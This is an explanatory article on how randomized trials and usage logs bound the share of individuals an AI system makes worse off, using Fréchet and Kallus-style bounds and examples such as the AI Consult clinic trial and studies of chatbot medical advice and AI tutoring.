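# Can AI developers verify individual harm rates that data cannot identify?

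## What an individual harm rate is and why it is hard to measure

The individual harm rate of an AI system is the share of people who have an adverse outcome with the system and would not have had it otherwise. Tests of software, medicines and social programmes usually report the change in the average outcome instead. A system can improve the average, or leave it unchanged, while making some people worse off, because other people's gains offset the losses.

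In an A/B test, an online company gives a random part of its users a new version of a product and the rest the existing one. Such tests show how much the two measures can differ. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) gives an example in which half of the users in each group click. The change may affect nobody, or it may win over the half who would not have clicked before and put off the half who would have. Either possibility, or any mixture of the two, would produce the same click rates. Kallus calls the harm rate the "fraction negatively affected", meaning the share of people whom a change makes worse off.

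### Two outcomes for each person

Statisticians describe this situation with two potential outcomes for each person: Y(1), the outcome with the AI system, and Y(0), the outcome without it. Jerzy Neyman formalized the idea in 1923 and Donald Rubin later named it, according to *Identifiability, exchangeability and confounding revisited* (Greenland and Robins, 2009). Y(1) and Y(0) each equal 1 if the outcome is adverse, such as a missed diagnosis, and 0 otherwise, so everyone belongs to one of four response types. The epidemiologists' labels in the last column follow *Sufficient component cause simulations*, a paper on teaching methods.

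| Response type | Y(1), with the AI system | Y(0), without it | Epidemiologists' label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmed | 1 | 0 | Causal |
| Helped | 0 | 1 | Preventive |
| Adverse either way | 1 | 1 | Doomed |
| Fine either way | 0 | 0 | Immune |

The table makes two simplifying assumptions. The first is that one person's outcome does not depend on whether other people use the system. The second is that each person has a fixed outcome under each condition, although in reality chance may play a part. Statisticians dispute whether a true harm rate exists without the second assumption.

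Let p1 be the probability of the adverse outcome if everyone gets the AI system, and p0 the probability if everyone gets the baseline, meaning whatever the system is up against. With the system, the people who do badly are the harmed and those who do badly either way. Under the baseline they are the helped and, again, those who do badly either way. Subtracting one total from the other removes the group that they share:

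p1 − p0 = harm rate − benefit rate

The benefit rate is the share of people who avoid the adverse outcome with the system but would have had it under the baseline. In the A/B test, with a missing click as the adverse outcome, p1 and p0 are both 50%, so the harm rate and the benefit rate must be equal, but the identity does not determine their value. Both could be zero or 50%, for example. They could also be 25%, which Kallus gets by supposing that each person's two outcomes are independent tosses of a fair coin.

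### Why a larger trial does not settle it

A person either gets the AI system or does not, so we never see one of the two outcomes. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. In one of Holland's examples, a fourth grader spends a year on a new arithmetic course, and nobody can see how the same child would have scored after a year of the ordinary one. Even with a light switch, we can learn the effect of flicking it only by assuming that the lamp would otherwise have stayed as it was.

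Statisticians avoid this problem by estimating the average effect instead of individual effects. The average of a difference equals the difference between two averages, so they can estimate p1 from one group of people and p0 from another, then subtract to get the average effect, even though nobody contributed to both figures. The harm rate cannot be split into two averages this way, because it is the share of people for whom both Y(1) is 1 and Y(0) is 0, which depends on how the two outcomes are paired within each person.

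Counting the unknowns also shows why a trial's results don't determine the harm rate. The trial supplies two totals, p1 and p0, and the shares of the four response types must add up to 100%. That gives three equations for four unknown shares, which leaves one number free. Subtracting the share of people who do badly either way from p1 would give the harm rate, but the trial cannot measure that share.

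Adding participants to the A/B test does not narrow the range of possible harm rates. Increasing each group from 1,000 users to a million shrinks the 95% margin of error for the difference between the groups from about 4.4 percentage points to about 0.14, but the possible harm rates still run from roughly zero to roughly 50%.

Econometricians distinguish statistical imprecision from identification problems. Imprecision comes from having a finite sample and shrinks as the sample grows, whereas an identification problem would remain even with an infinite sample. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, traces the term to a 1949 article by Tjalling Koopmans and adds that only stronger assumptions or a different kind of data can ease such a problem. Missing data are the standard example. A bigger survey brings in more answers but also more people who do not answer,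 as Manski (2026) notes in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*. A randomized trial has the same problem by design, since each new participant adds an outcome that researchers can see and another, under the treatment not received, that they cannot.

Data and assumptions identify a quantity if an unlimited supply of such data would determine its exact value. They partially identify it if they confine it to a range, and the ends of the narrowest range they justify are its sharp bounds. Kallus proved that trial data identify the harm rate only in degenerate cases. In these cases, among people who are alike in every recorded respect, either all have the same outcome with the new version or all have the same outcome with the old one. For example, if nobody has the adverse outcome under the baseline, the system has harmed everyone who has it, so the harm rate is p1. Few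 products of interest meet the condition for identification.

Randomization still gives the AI group and the baseline group the same proportions of the four response types, apart from chance differences, because a coin toss doesn't depend on who is going to do well. Greenland and Robins point out that in small trials even a perfectly random procedure can produce groups that differ in age or sex, and hence in their outcomes, and that such differences become improbable only in larger ones. To keep the groups comparable, the trial must also retain its participants. Manski regards the ideal experiment, in which everyone complies and nobody drops out, as perhaps the only setting where researchers agree that the unseen outcomes are missing at random.

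Under those conditions a trial gives p1, p0 and a trustworthy average effect, but it cannot sort people into types. A harmed person in the AI group looks the same as someone who would have done badly either way, and a person in the baseline group whom the system would have harmed looks the same as someone who would have done well either way. Researchers can estimate average effects for subgroups, such as by age or experience, which may narrow the range of possible harm rates. But each of those estimates still compares two averages, as Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, and does not show whether the same person did worse with the system than they would have without it.

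### Harm as a comparison with what would have happened

Calling these people "harmed" assumes the counterfactual comparative account of harm. In Hanna's (2015) formulation, given in *Harm*, an event is overall harmful for a person if and only if that person would have been better off in the closest possible world where the event does not occur. The philosopher Adam Wingårdh, whose new objection to counterfactual accounts is the subject of LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), still describes them as the dominant ones.

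The account sometimes differs from everyday talk of harm. Under it, a thief who takes half of a lottery jackpot harms the winner, even though the winner is still rich. Someone who loses money on a chatbot's tip, but would have lost the same money on the same tip from a friend, has an adverse outcome either way, so the account does not count the chatbot's tip as harming them. Philosophers illustrate the problem with cases of preemption. Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them, so Bob is no worse off for Alice's theft, yet most people would say that Alice harmed him. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, answer that the relevant comparison in such a case includes only the direct effect of Alice's act on Bob, not its effect on Eve.

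That answer yields a different quantity. The harm rate counts only people who end up worse off once all of a treatment's effects are combined. Yan and colleagues construct a population in which the harm rate is zero because the treatment leaves everyone exactly as well off as before, even though its direct effect harms half the people and its indirect effect harms the other half.

Richens and colleagues also give the standard example of two options that a trial cannot tell apart. Half of the patients with a certain disease recover without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the remaining 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% recover in all. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. Both treatments raise recovery from 50% to 80%. With death as the adverse outcome, p0 is 50% and p1 is 20% for each. To calculate the harm rates,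 they assume that the allergy occurs independently of whether a patient would have recovered untreated. Half of the allergic 20% would then have lived without treatment 2.

| Share of all patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmed: die with treatment, would have recovered without | 0% | 10% |
| Helped: recover with treatment, would have died without | 30% | 40% |
| Die either way | 20% | 10% |
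| Recover either way | 50% | 40% |

The identity holds in both columns, since 0 − 30 and 10 − 40 both equal −30 percentage points. Richens and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the change in a person's expected utility equals the expected benefit minus the expected harm, each weighted by how much the person gains or loses. They assume doctors would prefer treatment 1, because it never kills a patient who would have lived.

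The two harm rates in the table come from the description of how the treatments work. A trial of treatment 2 would find death rates of 50% and 20%, which fit a harm rate of 10% no better than other rates between zero and 20%. The harm rate would be zero if the disease would have killed all the allergic patients, and 20% if they would all have recovered without treatment. A trial of treatment 1 also could not establish that the treatment harms nobody. To tell the treatments apart, we need to know about the allergy and that it is independent of the disease.

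### The choice of baseline

Holland insisted that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause, and the same is true of harm. Treatment 1 harms nobody when the alternative is no treatment. When the alternative is treatment 2, it harms the 16% of patients who die under treatment 1 and do not have the allergy (20% × 80%). Treatment 2 also harms 16% when the alternative is treatment 1, so replacing either with the other has an average effect of zero, as in the A/B test.

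AI products usually have several plausible baselines. Imagine a service that advises people on whether their symptoms need a doctor. The adverse outcome is a serious illness that goes untreated for too long, and 10 out of every 100 users have that outcome with the service. The figures below are invented, and a trial could supply only those in the second and last columns.

| Baseline | Adverse outcomes under the baseline | People the service harms | People the service helps | Average effect |
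|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 20 | 1 | 11 | −10 |
| Earlier version | 10 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Human professional | 6 | 7 | 3 | +4 |

The same ten people do badly with the service in every row, but the number of them who would have been fine without it varies. A developer who says the service harms 1% of its users and a critic who says 7% may therefore agree on every fact about the product and its users.

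The definition of harm does not specify which row's baseline to use. Richens and colleagues leave the choice to whoever asks the question, and observe that ordinary statements about harm often imply a baseline. A doctor whose guidelines require treatment 1 but who gives no treatment harms the patients whom treatment 1 would have saved, 30% of the total. A passer-by with no duty of care who also gives no treatment harms no one, because the baseline for a passer-by is doing nothing. The implied baseline is often less obvious for AI systems, and a harm rate has no definite meaning unless its baseline is stated.

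Harm comparisons against different baselines can also be circular. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) gives a hypothetical tuberculosis example with six possible outcomes, from death to a full cure without side effects. Strong antibiotics leave at least half of patients better off than no treatment does, and weak antibiotics leave at least half better off than strong ones do. Yet weak antibiotics leave between two thirds and five sixths of patients worse off than no treatment does. A developer who tests each release only against the previous one could encounter the same circularity when there are more than two possible outcomes. This cannot happen with a yes-or-no outcome, because the identity makes the share of people harmed minus the share helped equal to p1 − p0, and these differences add up from one release to the next.

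### Figures that resemble a harm rate

The rate of bad outcomes among users is the quantity most easily mistaken for the individual harm rate. Yan and colleagues cite a lung cancer trial in which severe adverse events occurred in 67.2% of patients given pembrolizumab with chemotherapy and 65.8% of those given a placebo with chemotherapy. Most of the pembrolizumab patients who had such an event might well have had one without the drug. Taken at face value, the percentages imply a harm rate of at least 1.4%, because their difference equals the harm rate minus the benefit rate, and the benefit rate cannot be negative. They do not show how much higher the harm rate is.

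A count of faulty outputs is even further from the individual harm rate. In a 2024 study by Andrikyan and colleagues, which Sawant and Stensrud cite, medical experts judged a considerable portion of chatbots' medical advice "potentially harmful". Such a rating applies to the text of an answer, but the person who reads it may ignore it, check it with a pharmacist, or have been about to make the same mistake anyway. An accurate answer can also do harm, for example by reassuring someone about one symptom so that they cancel an appointment at which a doctor would have found another disease. Such ratings are useful for improving a product, but the share of answers rated harmful can be high while the harm rate is low, or the reverse.

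Some statisticians want to treat the average effect, p1 − p0, as the proper measure of harm. Sawant and Stensrud call a treatment harmful in the "interventionist" sense if it lowers expected utility across the population. A trial identifies the average effect, so a developer who reports "no harm on average" may be making a well-supported claim. But that claim is compatible with an individual harm rate of zero and, in the A/B test, with one of 50%.

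The data so far have come from experiments, but much of what is known about AI systems in use comes from logs of ordinary use, where people or institutions chose whether to use the system. Because use was not randomly assigned, users and non-users may differ in ways that affect their outcomes whatever the system does. People who consult a symptom checker, for example, may be sicker, more anxious or better educated than people who do not. The rate of adverse outcomes among users may then differ from p1, and the rate among non-users from p0. A developer with a complete log of millions of conversations can therefore be unable to determine the average effect as well as the harm rate. Regulators may want to know how many people a system has made worse off, or at least to be assured that the number is small. Which of these claims can trials and logs support, when neither ever shows both outcomes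 for the same person?

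## The range of harm rates that a randomized trial allows

A randomized trial can narrow the harm rate to a range but cannot identify its exact value. Suppose that 30% of people have the adverse outcome with an AI system and 20% have it under the baseline. The system must harm at least 10% of people to account for the extra adverse outcomes. It cannot harm more than 30%, because only 30% have the adverse outcome with the system.

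### From two percentages to a range

We can write this reasoning as a formula using a two-by-two table. The rows sort people by their outcome with the system and the columns by their outcome under the baseline, so each response type has its own cell. The trial leaves one free parameter, d, which is the share of people who do badly either way.

| | Adverse under the baseline | Fine under the baseline | Total |
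|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse with the system | d | p1 − d (harmed) | p1 |
| Fine with the system | p0 − d (helped) | 1 − p1 − p0 + d | 1 − p1 |
| Total | p0 | 1 − p0 | 1 |

No cell can contain a negative share of people, which limits the possible values of d. Because of the harmed and helped cells, d cannot exceed p1 or p0. Because of the bottom right cell, d must be at least p1 + p0 − 1, and d itself cannot be below zero. The harm rate is p1 − d, so it is lowest when d is as large as possible and highest when d is as small as possible. Putting in those limits gives

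max(0, p1 − p0) ≤ harm rate ≤ min(p1, 1 − p0)

These are Fréchet bounds, the limits that two separate probabilities place on the probability that both events occur. They are named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, who published on the subject in 1935. The lower bound is p1 − p0, the excess of adverse outcomes with the system, or zero if there is no excess. Every harmed person does badly with the system, so the harm rate is at most p1, and would have done well without it, so the rate is also at most 1 − p0. The upper bound is the smaller of these two limits.

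The bounds are sharp because populations can reach them. Suppose that in a population of a hundred people, the system would produce the adverse outcome in persons 1 to 30 and the baseline would produce it in persons 1 to 20. The system harms only persons 21 to 30, so the harm rate is 10%. In a second population, the system would produce the outcome in the same thirty people, but the baseline would produce it in persons 81 to 100. The system then harms all thirty and helps the other twenty, so the harm rate is 30%. Mixing the two populations in different proportions gives every harm rate in between. A trial in any of these populations would find adverse outcome rates of 30% with the system and 20% with the baseline, however many people took part.

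When p1 and p0 add up to more than 100%, some people must do badly either way. If p1 is 70% and p0 is 60%, for example, at least 30% of people do badly either way, so the harm rate is at most 70% − 30% = 40%, which equals 1 − p0.

The distance between the bounds is the smallest of p1, p0, 1 − p1 and 1 − p0. It is largest, at 50 percentage points, in the A/B test where half of each group clicks. The range is narrow if the adverse outcome is rare or nearly universal in either arm.

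### A trial with a rare outcome: AI Consult

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested AI Consult, an AI aid for clinicians, at 16 clinics in Kenya. AI Consult runs on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o inside the clinics' electronic record system. It checks what the clinician enters about a patient, shows a green, yellow or red signal, and offers advice that the clinician can ignore.

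The researchers randomized clinicians instead of patients, because a clinician could not realistically switch between working with and without the aid. Of 103 clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma who provide much of Kenya's primary care, 52 had AI Consult and 51 did not. They saw 9,691 enrolled patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned the patients on days 3 and 14, and physicians judged the reported events without knowing which arm each patient was in.

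Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and for 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). Taken at face value, these figures allow a harm rate from 0.2% to 2.2%, or, before rounding, from about 1,500 to about 21,700 people harmed per million patients. At the low end, AI Consult caused a few failures and prevented none. At the high end, it caused every failure in its arm and prevented every failure that would have occurred without it.

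Sampling error widens the range of possible harm rates. If patients' outcomes were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 0.4 percentage points for the failure rate with AI Consult and 0.6 points for the difference between the arms. But patients who see the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, so each patient adds less information. When planning the trial, Agweyu and colleagues assumed a design effect of 1.5, meaning that clustering increases the variance by half. On that assumption, the 4,693 patients provide about as much information as 3,100 independent ones, and the margins grow to roughly 0.5 and 0.7 points. The failure rate with AI Consult could then be as high as 2.7%, and the difference could favor either arm. Read cautiously, the trial therefore allows a harm rate between zero and about 2.7%.

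The 0.2% lower bound is weak evidence of harm for another reason. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the researchers estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI Consult, with a 95% interval from 13 fewer to one more. The mix of clinics differed between the two arms (the largest clinic supplied 23% of the patients with AI Consult and 9% of those without), which may be why the raw comparison shows more failures with AI Consult and the adjusted one shows fewer. If AI Consult lowered the failure rate, the lower bound is zero. The upper bound depends much less on which comparison is right, because it comes from the AI arm alone.

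A trial ten times as large would shrink the margins of error by about two thirds but leave the gap between the bounds at roughly two percentage points. Zhang and Richardson (2025) note in *Individual Treatment Effect* that confidence intervals for the average effect shrink as a trial grows, but prediction intervals for the effect on one person generally do not shrink to zero. In the AI Consult figures, at least 95.8% of patients would have had the same outcome with or without the aid, whatever the true harm rate within the 0.2% to 2.2% range. A prediction of "no effect" for any one patient would therefore very likely be correct, even if a huge trial proved that the average effect was not zero.

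### When the adverse outcome is common

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) studied common outcomes. The researchers asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine being the patient at home in medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a course of action on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use, mostly a search engine. Each of the four groups supplied 600 answers.

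On their own, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using them did so in at most 34.5% of cases. The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck* reports that the control group did so in 47%. If the adverse outcome is failing to name any relevant condition, p1 is 65.5% and p0 is 53%, so the harm rate lies between 12.5% and 47%. At least one answer in eight was therefore worse than it would have been with the person's usual sources. The difference between the groups has a margin of error of about 5.5 points, or about 8 if we count each pair of answers as one because most people answered twice, so the lower bound stays above zero after allowing for sampling error.

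Participants chose the correct course of action 43% of the time overall, and Bean and colleagues found no significant difference between the chatbot groups and the control group. If p1 and p0, the rates of wrong choices with and without a chatbot, are both 57%, the average effect is zero, but the harm rate can be anything from zero to 43%. The chatbots may have changed nobody's choice, or they may have turned 43% of the choices from right to wrong and another 43% from wrong to right.

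| Trial and adverse outcome | p1 | p0 | Lowest harm rate | Highest harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Consult: treatment failure | 2.2% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| AI Consult: hospitalization or death | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Chatbots: no relevant condition named | 65.5% | 53% | 12.5% | 47% |
| Chatbots: wrong course of action | 57% | 57% | 0% | 43% |

The table shows that how much we can learn from a trial about individual harm depends largely on how frequent the outcome is. The rows cannot be used to compare danger, because the participants in the chatbot study were role-playing and nobody fell ill because of a wrong answer. They also used models from 2024, which have since been replaced.

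### A ceiling from AI users alone

For a rare outcome, the upper bound on the harm rate is p1, the share of users who have the adverse outcome. Everyone the system harms is among those users. If a developer follows up every user and finds the outcome in 1% of them, the system harmed at most 1% of users through that outcome. The developer can establish this bound without randomization or a control group.

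The upper limit on the harm rate also holds whichever baseline is chosen. Ten in every hundred users of the imaginary symptom service did badly with it, so it harmed at most ten in every hundred.

Sometimes the follow-up finds no adverse outcomes at all. That does not prove the risk is zero, since a small sample can easily miss a rare event. If the true risk is p and users' outcomes are independent, the chance of seeing no events among n users is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest risk that would still leave a 5% chance of an empty record, set

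(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

and take logarithms, which gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Zero events among 300 users thus supports a ceiling of 1% at 95% confidence, and zero among 3,000 supports 0.1%. A single event raises the 3 to about 4.7, and two events raise it to about 6.3. Clustering weakens the result here too: with a design effect of 1.5, 3,000 users count as 2,000 and the ceiling becomes 0.15%.

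Setting such a ceiling takes far fewer people than comparing arms. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in events as rare as hospitalization and death would have taken more than 100,000 patients. Yet 14 of the 4,693 patients with AI Consult died or went to hospital, which puts the harm rate for those events below about 0.5%, even allowing for sampling error. The ceiling does not show whether AI Consult caused more of these events than it prevented, which would have required the larger trial.

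Even a small amount of missing follow-up can raise the ceiling on a harm rate substantially. The AI Consult researchers lost touch with 61 patients in the AI arm and 29 in the other. If treatment failed for all 61, the failure rate with AI Consult was 3.4%, not 2.2%. They also excluded 130 patients in the AI arm who had seen more than one clinician, and if treatment failed for all of those as well, the rate was 6.0%. These worst cases are probably far from the truth, but they raise the rate by more than sampling error does. If a developer finds no events among 3,000 users but cannot reach 30 of them, the worst-case rate is at least 1%, ten times the 0.1% that the 3/n rule gives.

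The ceiling also applies only to the outcome and period studied. A 14-day study would miss a delayed diagnosis discovered after a month. And when the outcome is common, p1 is too high to be reassuring. In the lung cancer trial described earlier, the pembrolizumab patients alone give a ceiling of 67.2%. The control group does help there, because severe adverse events were almost as common in it, which lowers the upper bound to 34.2%.

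### Narrowing the range with recorded characteristics

Trials usually record more than the outcome, and characteristics such as age or experience can bring the bounds closer together. Kallus calculates the Fréchet bounds separately for people who are alike in every recorded respect, averages them over the population, and proves that the result is sharp. In Kallus's notation an outcome of 1 is good, such as finding a job. With 1 as the adverse outcome, the bounds become

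E[max(0, p1(X) − p0(X))] ≤ harm rate ≤ E[min(p1(X), 1 − p0(X))]

X stands for the characteristics recorded before treatment, p1(X) and p0(X) are the risks among people with the same X, and E is the average over everyone.

Imagine an AI assistant that distracts experienced workers and guides new ones, with equal numbers of each. The adverse outcome is a serious mistake.

| Group | Risk without the assistant | Risk with it | Lowest harm rate | Highest harm rate |
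|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced workers | 10% | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| New workers | 30% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Average of the two groups | 20% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Everyone, ignoring experience | 20% | 20% | 0% | 20% |

The average effect across all workers is zero, which does not show whether the assistant harmed anyone. Splitting the workers by experience shows that it harmed at least 10% of them, because the extra mistakes among experienced workers must have been made by people who would not have made them without the assistant. Gains among new workers do not lower that minimum.

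Data on users' characteristics can also lower the upper bound, even when the system has no average effect on any group. Suppose that half of the users have a 10% risk of a bad outcome and the other half a 90% risk, with or without the system. The overall risk is 50% in both arms, which allows a harm rate from zero to 50%. But only 10% of the low-risk users do badly with the system, so it harms at most 10% of them. Only 10% of the high-risk users would have done well without the system, so it harms at most 10% of them too. The overall harm rate is therefore at most 10%.

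The lower bound rises when the system raises the risk for some groups and lowers it for others, and the upper bound falls when people's characteristics separate those who will probably do badly from those who will probably do well. AI Consult's results offer little scope for either change. The upper bound would fall only if some group of patients had failure rates adding up to more than 100% across the two arms, which is hard to imagine when the overall failure rate is about 2%. As for the lower bound, Agweyu and colleagues found no evidence that the effect varied between the subgroups they examined.

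The gap between the averaged bounds is the average of the gaps within groups, so it disappears only in the cases described earlier, where one of the two risks in every group is exactly zero or 100%. In a simulation, Kallus made the characteristics steadily better at predicting the outcomes, and the range shrank from between zero and 50% to a single point at 25%, but real records rarely predict outcomes that well.

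The same method applies to a plan that gives the system only to some people. If only new workers get the assistant, nothing changes for experienced workers, and the harm rate across the whole workforce falls from 10–20% to 0–5%. The average risk also falls, from 20% to 10%. A developer would need the results split by experience to discover this, because the overall figures show no effect.

### Estimating the bounds when the prediction models are wrong

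With only two groups, the calculation is simple. With dozens of characteristics, almost nobody shares all of them with anyone else, so statisticians have to predict the risks with a model, which may be wrong. The lower bound counts increases in risk and ignores decreases, so when there are many small groups, adding up the increases that chance alone produces would suggest harm where none exists. One of the clinics in the AI Consult trial had only 24 patients without the aid. At a 2% failure rate, a group that small would have no failures more often than not, and any failure among the clinic's AI patients would then look like an increase.

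Kallus avoids this problem by dividing the data into parts, five in the simulation. A model trained on four parts predicts which kinds of people face a higher risk with the system, and the fifth part is used to measure the average effect on people of those kinds. This is repeated until each part has been held back once. Because the prediction and the measurement use different people, chance patterns in the training data do not count as harm.

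This is also why a bad model makes the bounds less informative but not false. In the example of the workers, a good model flags the experienced ones, whose risk rises by 20 points. They are half of the workforce, so the lower bound is 10%. A useless model might flag everyone, in which case the measured effect would average +20 and −20 and the lower bound would be zero. No way of flagging people can push the calculated bound above the sharp lower bound, because flagging anyone whose risk does not rise can only lower it or leave it the same. For the upper bound, the model predicts whether p1(X) or 1 − p0(X) is the smaller limit for each kind of person. A wrong prediction means using the larger limit, which makes the upper bound higher than it needs to be.

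Errors therefore widen the range without making it exclude the true harm rate, apart from sampling error, for which Kallus provides confidence intervals. The argument needs few other assumptions in a randomized trial, because the researchers know each person's chance of getting the system. If the data are instead records of ordinary use, the recorded characteristics must account for every relevant difference between users and non-users, and the analyst must correctly model either who uses the system or how risk depends on those characteristics.

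Kallus applied the method to data from a large French experiment by Behaghel, Crépon and Gurgand, which compared standard unemployment benefits with counselling from a public or a private provider. The adverse outcome was being jobless after six months. Moving everyone from private to public counselling would slightly raise employment on average, so a government might do it, particularly if it saved money. The lower bound on the harm rate was zero without the job seekers' characteristics, but with them both the bound and the lower end of its confidence interval were above zero, so the change would leave some people jobless who would have found work with a private counsellor. The same was true of moving people from standard benefits to either kind of counselling. The characteristics predicted employment rather poorly and Kallus used simple linear models, so even modest data can be enough to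 demonstrate harm.

The method cannot show which people were harmed. Kallus suggests starting with the groups whose predicted risk rises and looking at how they differ from everyone else, although some people in those groups will have benefited. The bounds also apply only to the study population. If participants differ from eventual users in ways that nobody recorded, the harm rate among users may lie outside the range.

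It is much harder to show that a system harms nobody than to show that it harms someone. The upper bound on the harm rate is zero only if, in every group, either nobody does badly with the system or everybody would have done badly without it. The first condition would hold for an outcome that never occurs among users, but a finite trial can show only that such an outcome is rare. Larger trials and better records can therefore show that harm exists, or that its rate is below some positive level, but they cannot show that there is no harm.

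### Outcomes with more than two values

Many outcomes come in degrees, such as pain, income or the severity of an illness. For these outcomes, the harm rate is the share of people whose outcome is worse with the system than it would have been under the baseline. Kallus extends the sharp bounds to this case using a 1982 result by G. D. Makarov, which Yan and colleagues also use. Zhang and Richardson also derive bounds for graded and continuous outcomes.

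If a higher Y is worse, the bounds without any recorded characteristics are as follows, where the maximum and minimum are over every possible threshold t:

- Lower bound: the maximum of P(Y(1) > t) − P(Y(0) ≥ t)
- Upper bound: 1 plus the minimum of P(Y(1) > t) − P(Y(0) ≥ t)

The lower bound applies the reasoning for yes-or-no outcomes at each threshold t. If more people end up above t with the system than end up at or above t without it, the system must have moved the excess from below t to above it. The upper bound is based on people who cannot have been harmed, because they would be at or below t with the system and at or above t without it. When we have data on people's characteristics, we again calculate the bounds within each group and average them.

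Suppose an illness can be absent (0), mild (1) or severe (2). Under the baseline, 50% of people have no illness, 30% have a mild case and 20% have a severe one. With the system, the shares are 60%, 10% and 30%. The average severity is 0.7 in both arms, but severe illness is ten percentage points more common with the system, so the harm rate is at least 10%. It is at most 40%, the share of people who are ill with the system, because people who have no illness with the system cannot be worse off than under the baseline.

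Fine-grained measures can make the range wider. If the same 100 blood pressure readings appear in both arms of a trial, the system may have affected no one. It may also have raised 99 people's readings to the next higher one and lowered the highest reading to the lowest, which would be a harm rate of 99%. Most of those increases might be too small to matter. Kallus's formula can be limited to changes larger than a chosen amount, which excludes trivial harms but requires someone to decide how large a change must be to count.

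Estimation is harder too, because the best threshold can differ between kinds of people and a model has to learn it. A badly chosen threshold still gives valid bounds, but they are wider. Developers can also choose one clinically meaningful threshold in advance, such as severe illness in the example above, and use the yes-or-no formula. The harm rate for severe illness is between 10% and 30%, but this range excludes people whom the system makes mildly ill when they would otherwise have been healthy.

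## Assumptions that narrow the range to a number

To report a single harm rate instead of a range, a developer has to assume something about how each person's two outcomes are related. Once a trial has measured p1 and p0, any assumption that determines the share of people who would do badly either way also determines the harm rate. Most of the support for that assumption has to come from outside the trial.

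### Assuming that the system harms no one, or helps no one

Monotonicity is the assumption either that the system harms no one or that it helps no one. If it harms no one, the harm rate is zero and the benefit rate is p0 − p1. If it helps no one, the benefit rate is zero and the harm rate is p1 − p0. In the AI Consult trial, treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the aid and 2.0% without it, so assuming the aid helped no one gives a harm rate of 0.2%.

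An audit cannot assume that the AI harms no one, because that is what it is supposed to find out. Assuming that the AI helps no one gives the lowest harm rate that the data allow, even though it sounds pessimistic. If AI Consult prevented failures in 1% of patients, for example, it must have caused failures in 1.2% to produce the same totals.

Researchers have often made the assumption anyway. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) traces its use for harm rates to a 2012 paper by Huang and colleagues. In a 1989 study of pregnant smokers, Permutt and Hebel assumed that any woman who would quit without a support programme would also quit with it. That is plausible for advice and encouragement, but less so for cash payments, which can weaken people's own reasons for quitting, as Christy and Kowalski (2024) point out in *Counting Defiers*.

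### What data can show about monotonicity

Data can refute either version of the assumption. If the system harms no one, the adverse outcome cannot be more common with it than without it, overall or in any subgroup, so one subgroup with a higher risk under the system refutes "harms no one". Likewise, one subgroup with a lower risk refutes "helps no one". The AI assistant that distracted experienced workers and guided new ones violates both versions, although its average effect was zero. The difference in risk has to be larger than chance would produce, and an analyst who checks twenty subgroups at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm.

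Graded outcomes allow another test. In the earlier example of an illness that can be absent, mild or severe, the system reduced the share of people who were ill from 50% to 40% but raised the share who were severely ill from 20% to 30%. The drop in illness would be impossible if the system helped no one, and the rise in severe illness would be impossible if it harmed no one, so the trial refutes both versions of the assumption without dividing people into subgroups.

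No trial with a yes-or-no outcome can confirm monotonicity, except in the degenerate cases described earlier. If the system harms one person and helps another, one of the two does badly with the system and one does badly without it. The same is true of a pair in which one person does badly either way and the other does well either way. Repeatedly replacing the first kind of pair with the second turns any population into one in which the system harms no one or helps no one, without changing p1 or p0. Chen, Roth and Spiess (2025), in *Testing Monotonicity in a Finite Population*, use this construction to prove that a trial can never refute the claim that effects run in only one direction, if the claim does not specify which. Analyzing subgroups does not solve the problem, because the same replacement works within each of them.

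### Is monotonicity plausible for AI systems?

A well-known trial of AI tutoring counts against "harms no one". Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, randomized access to AI among high school students practising mathematics. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms at a large Turkish school took part in the fall of 2023, over four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some students had plain ChatGPT, some had a version that gave hints without revealing the answer, and the rest had no AI. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the results:

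| Compared with students who had no AI | Practice problems solved | Score on the later test |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ChatGPT | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Tutor version | 127% more | No difference |

Students scored lower on average on the test with plain ChatGPT, so some of them scored lower than they would have without it. This refutes "harms no one" for test scores, and the practice results refute "helps no one" for practice problems. A monotonicity assumption therefore has to specify the outcome as well as the system.

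The 17% is a difference in average scores, and it does not mean that ChatGPT harmed 17% of students. Suppose students without AI averaged 50 points out of 100 and those with ChatGPT averaged 17% less, or 41.5. No student can lose more than 100 points, so at least 8.5% of students must have lost points. The true share could be far higher, because nearly every student could have lost a few points.

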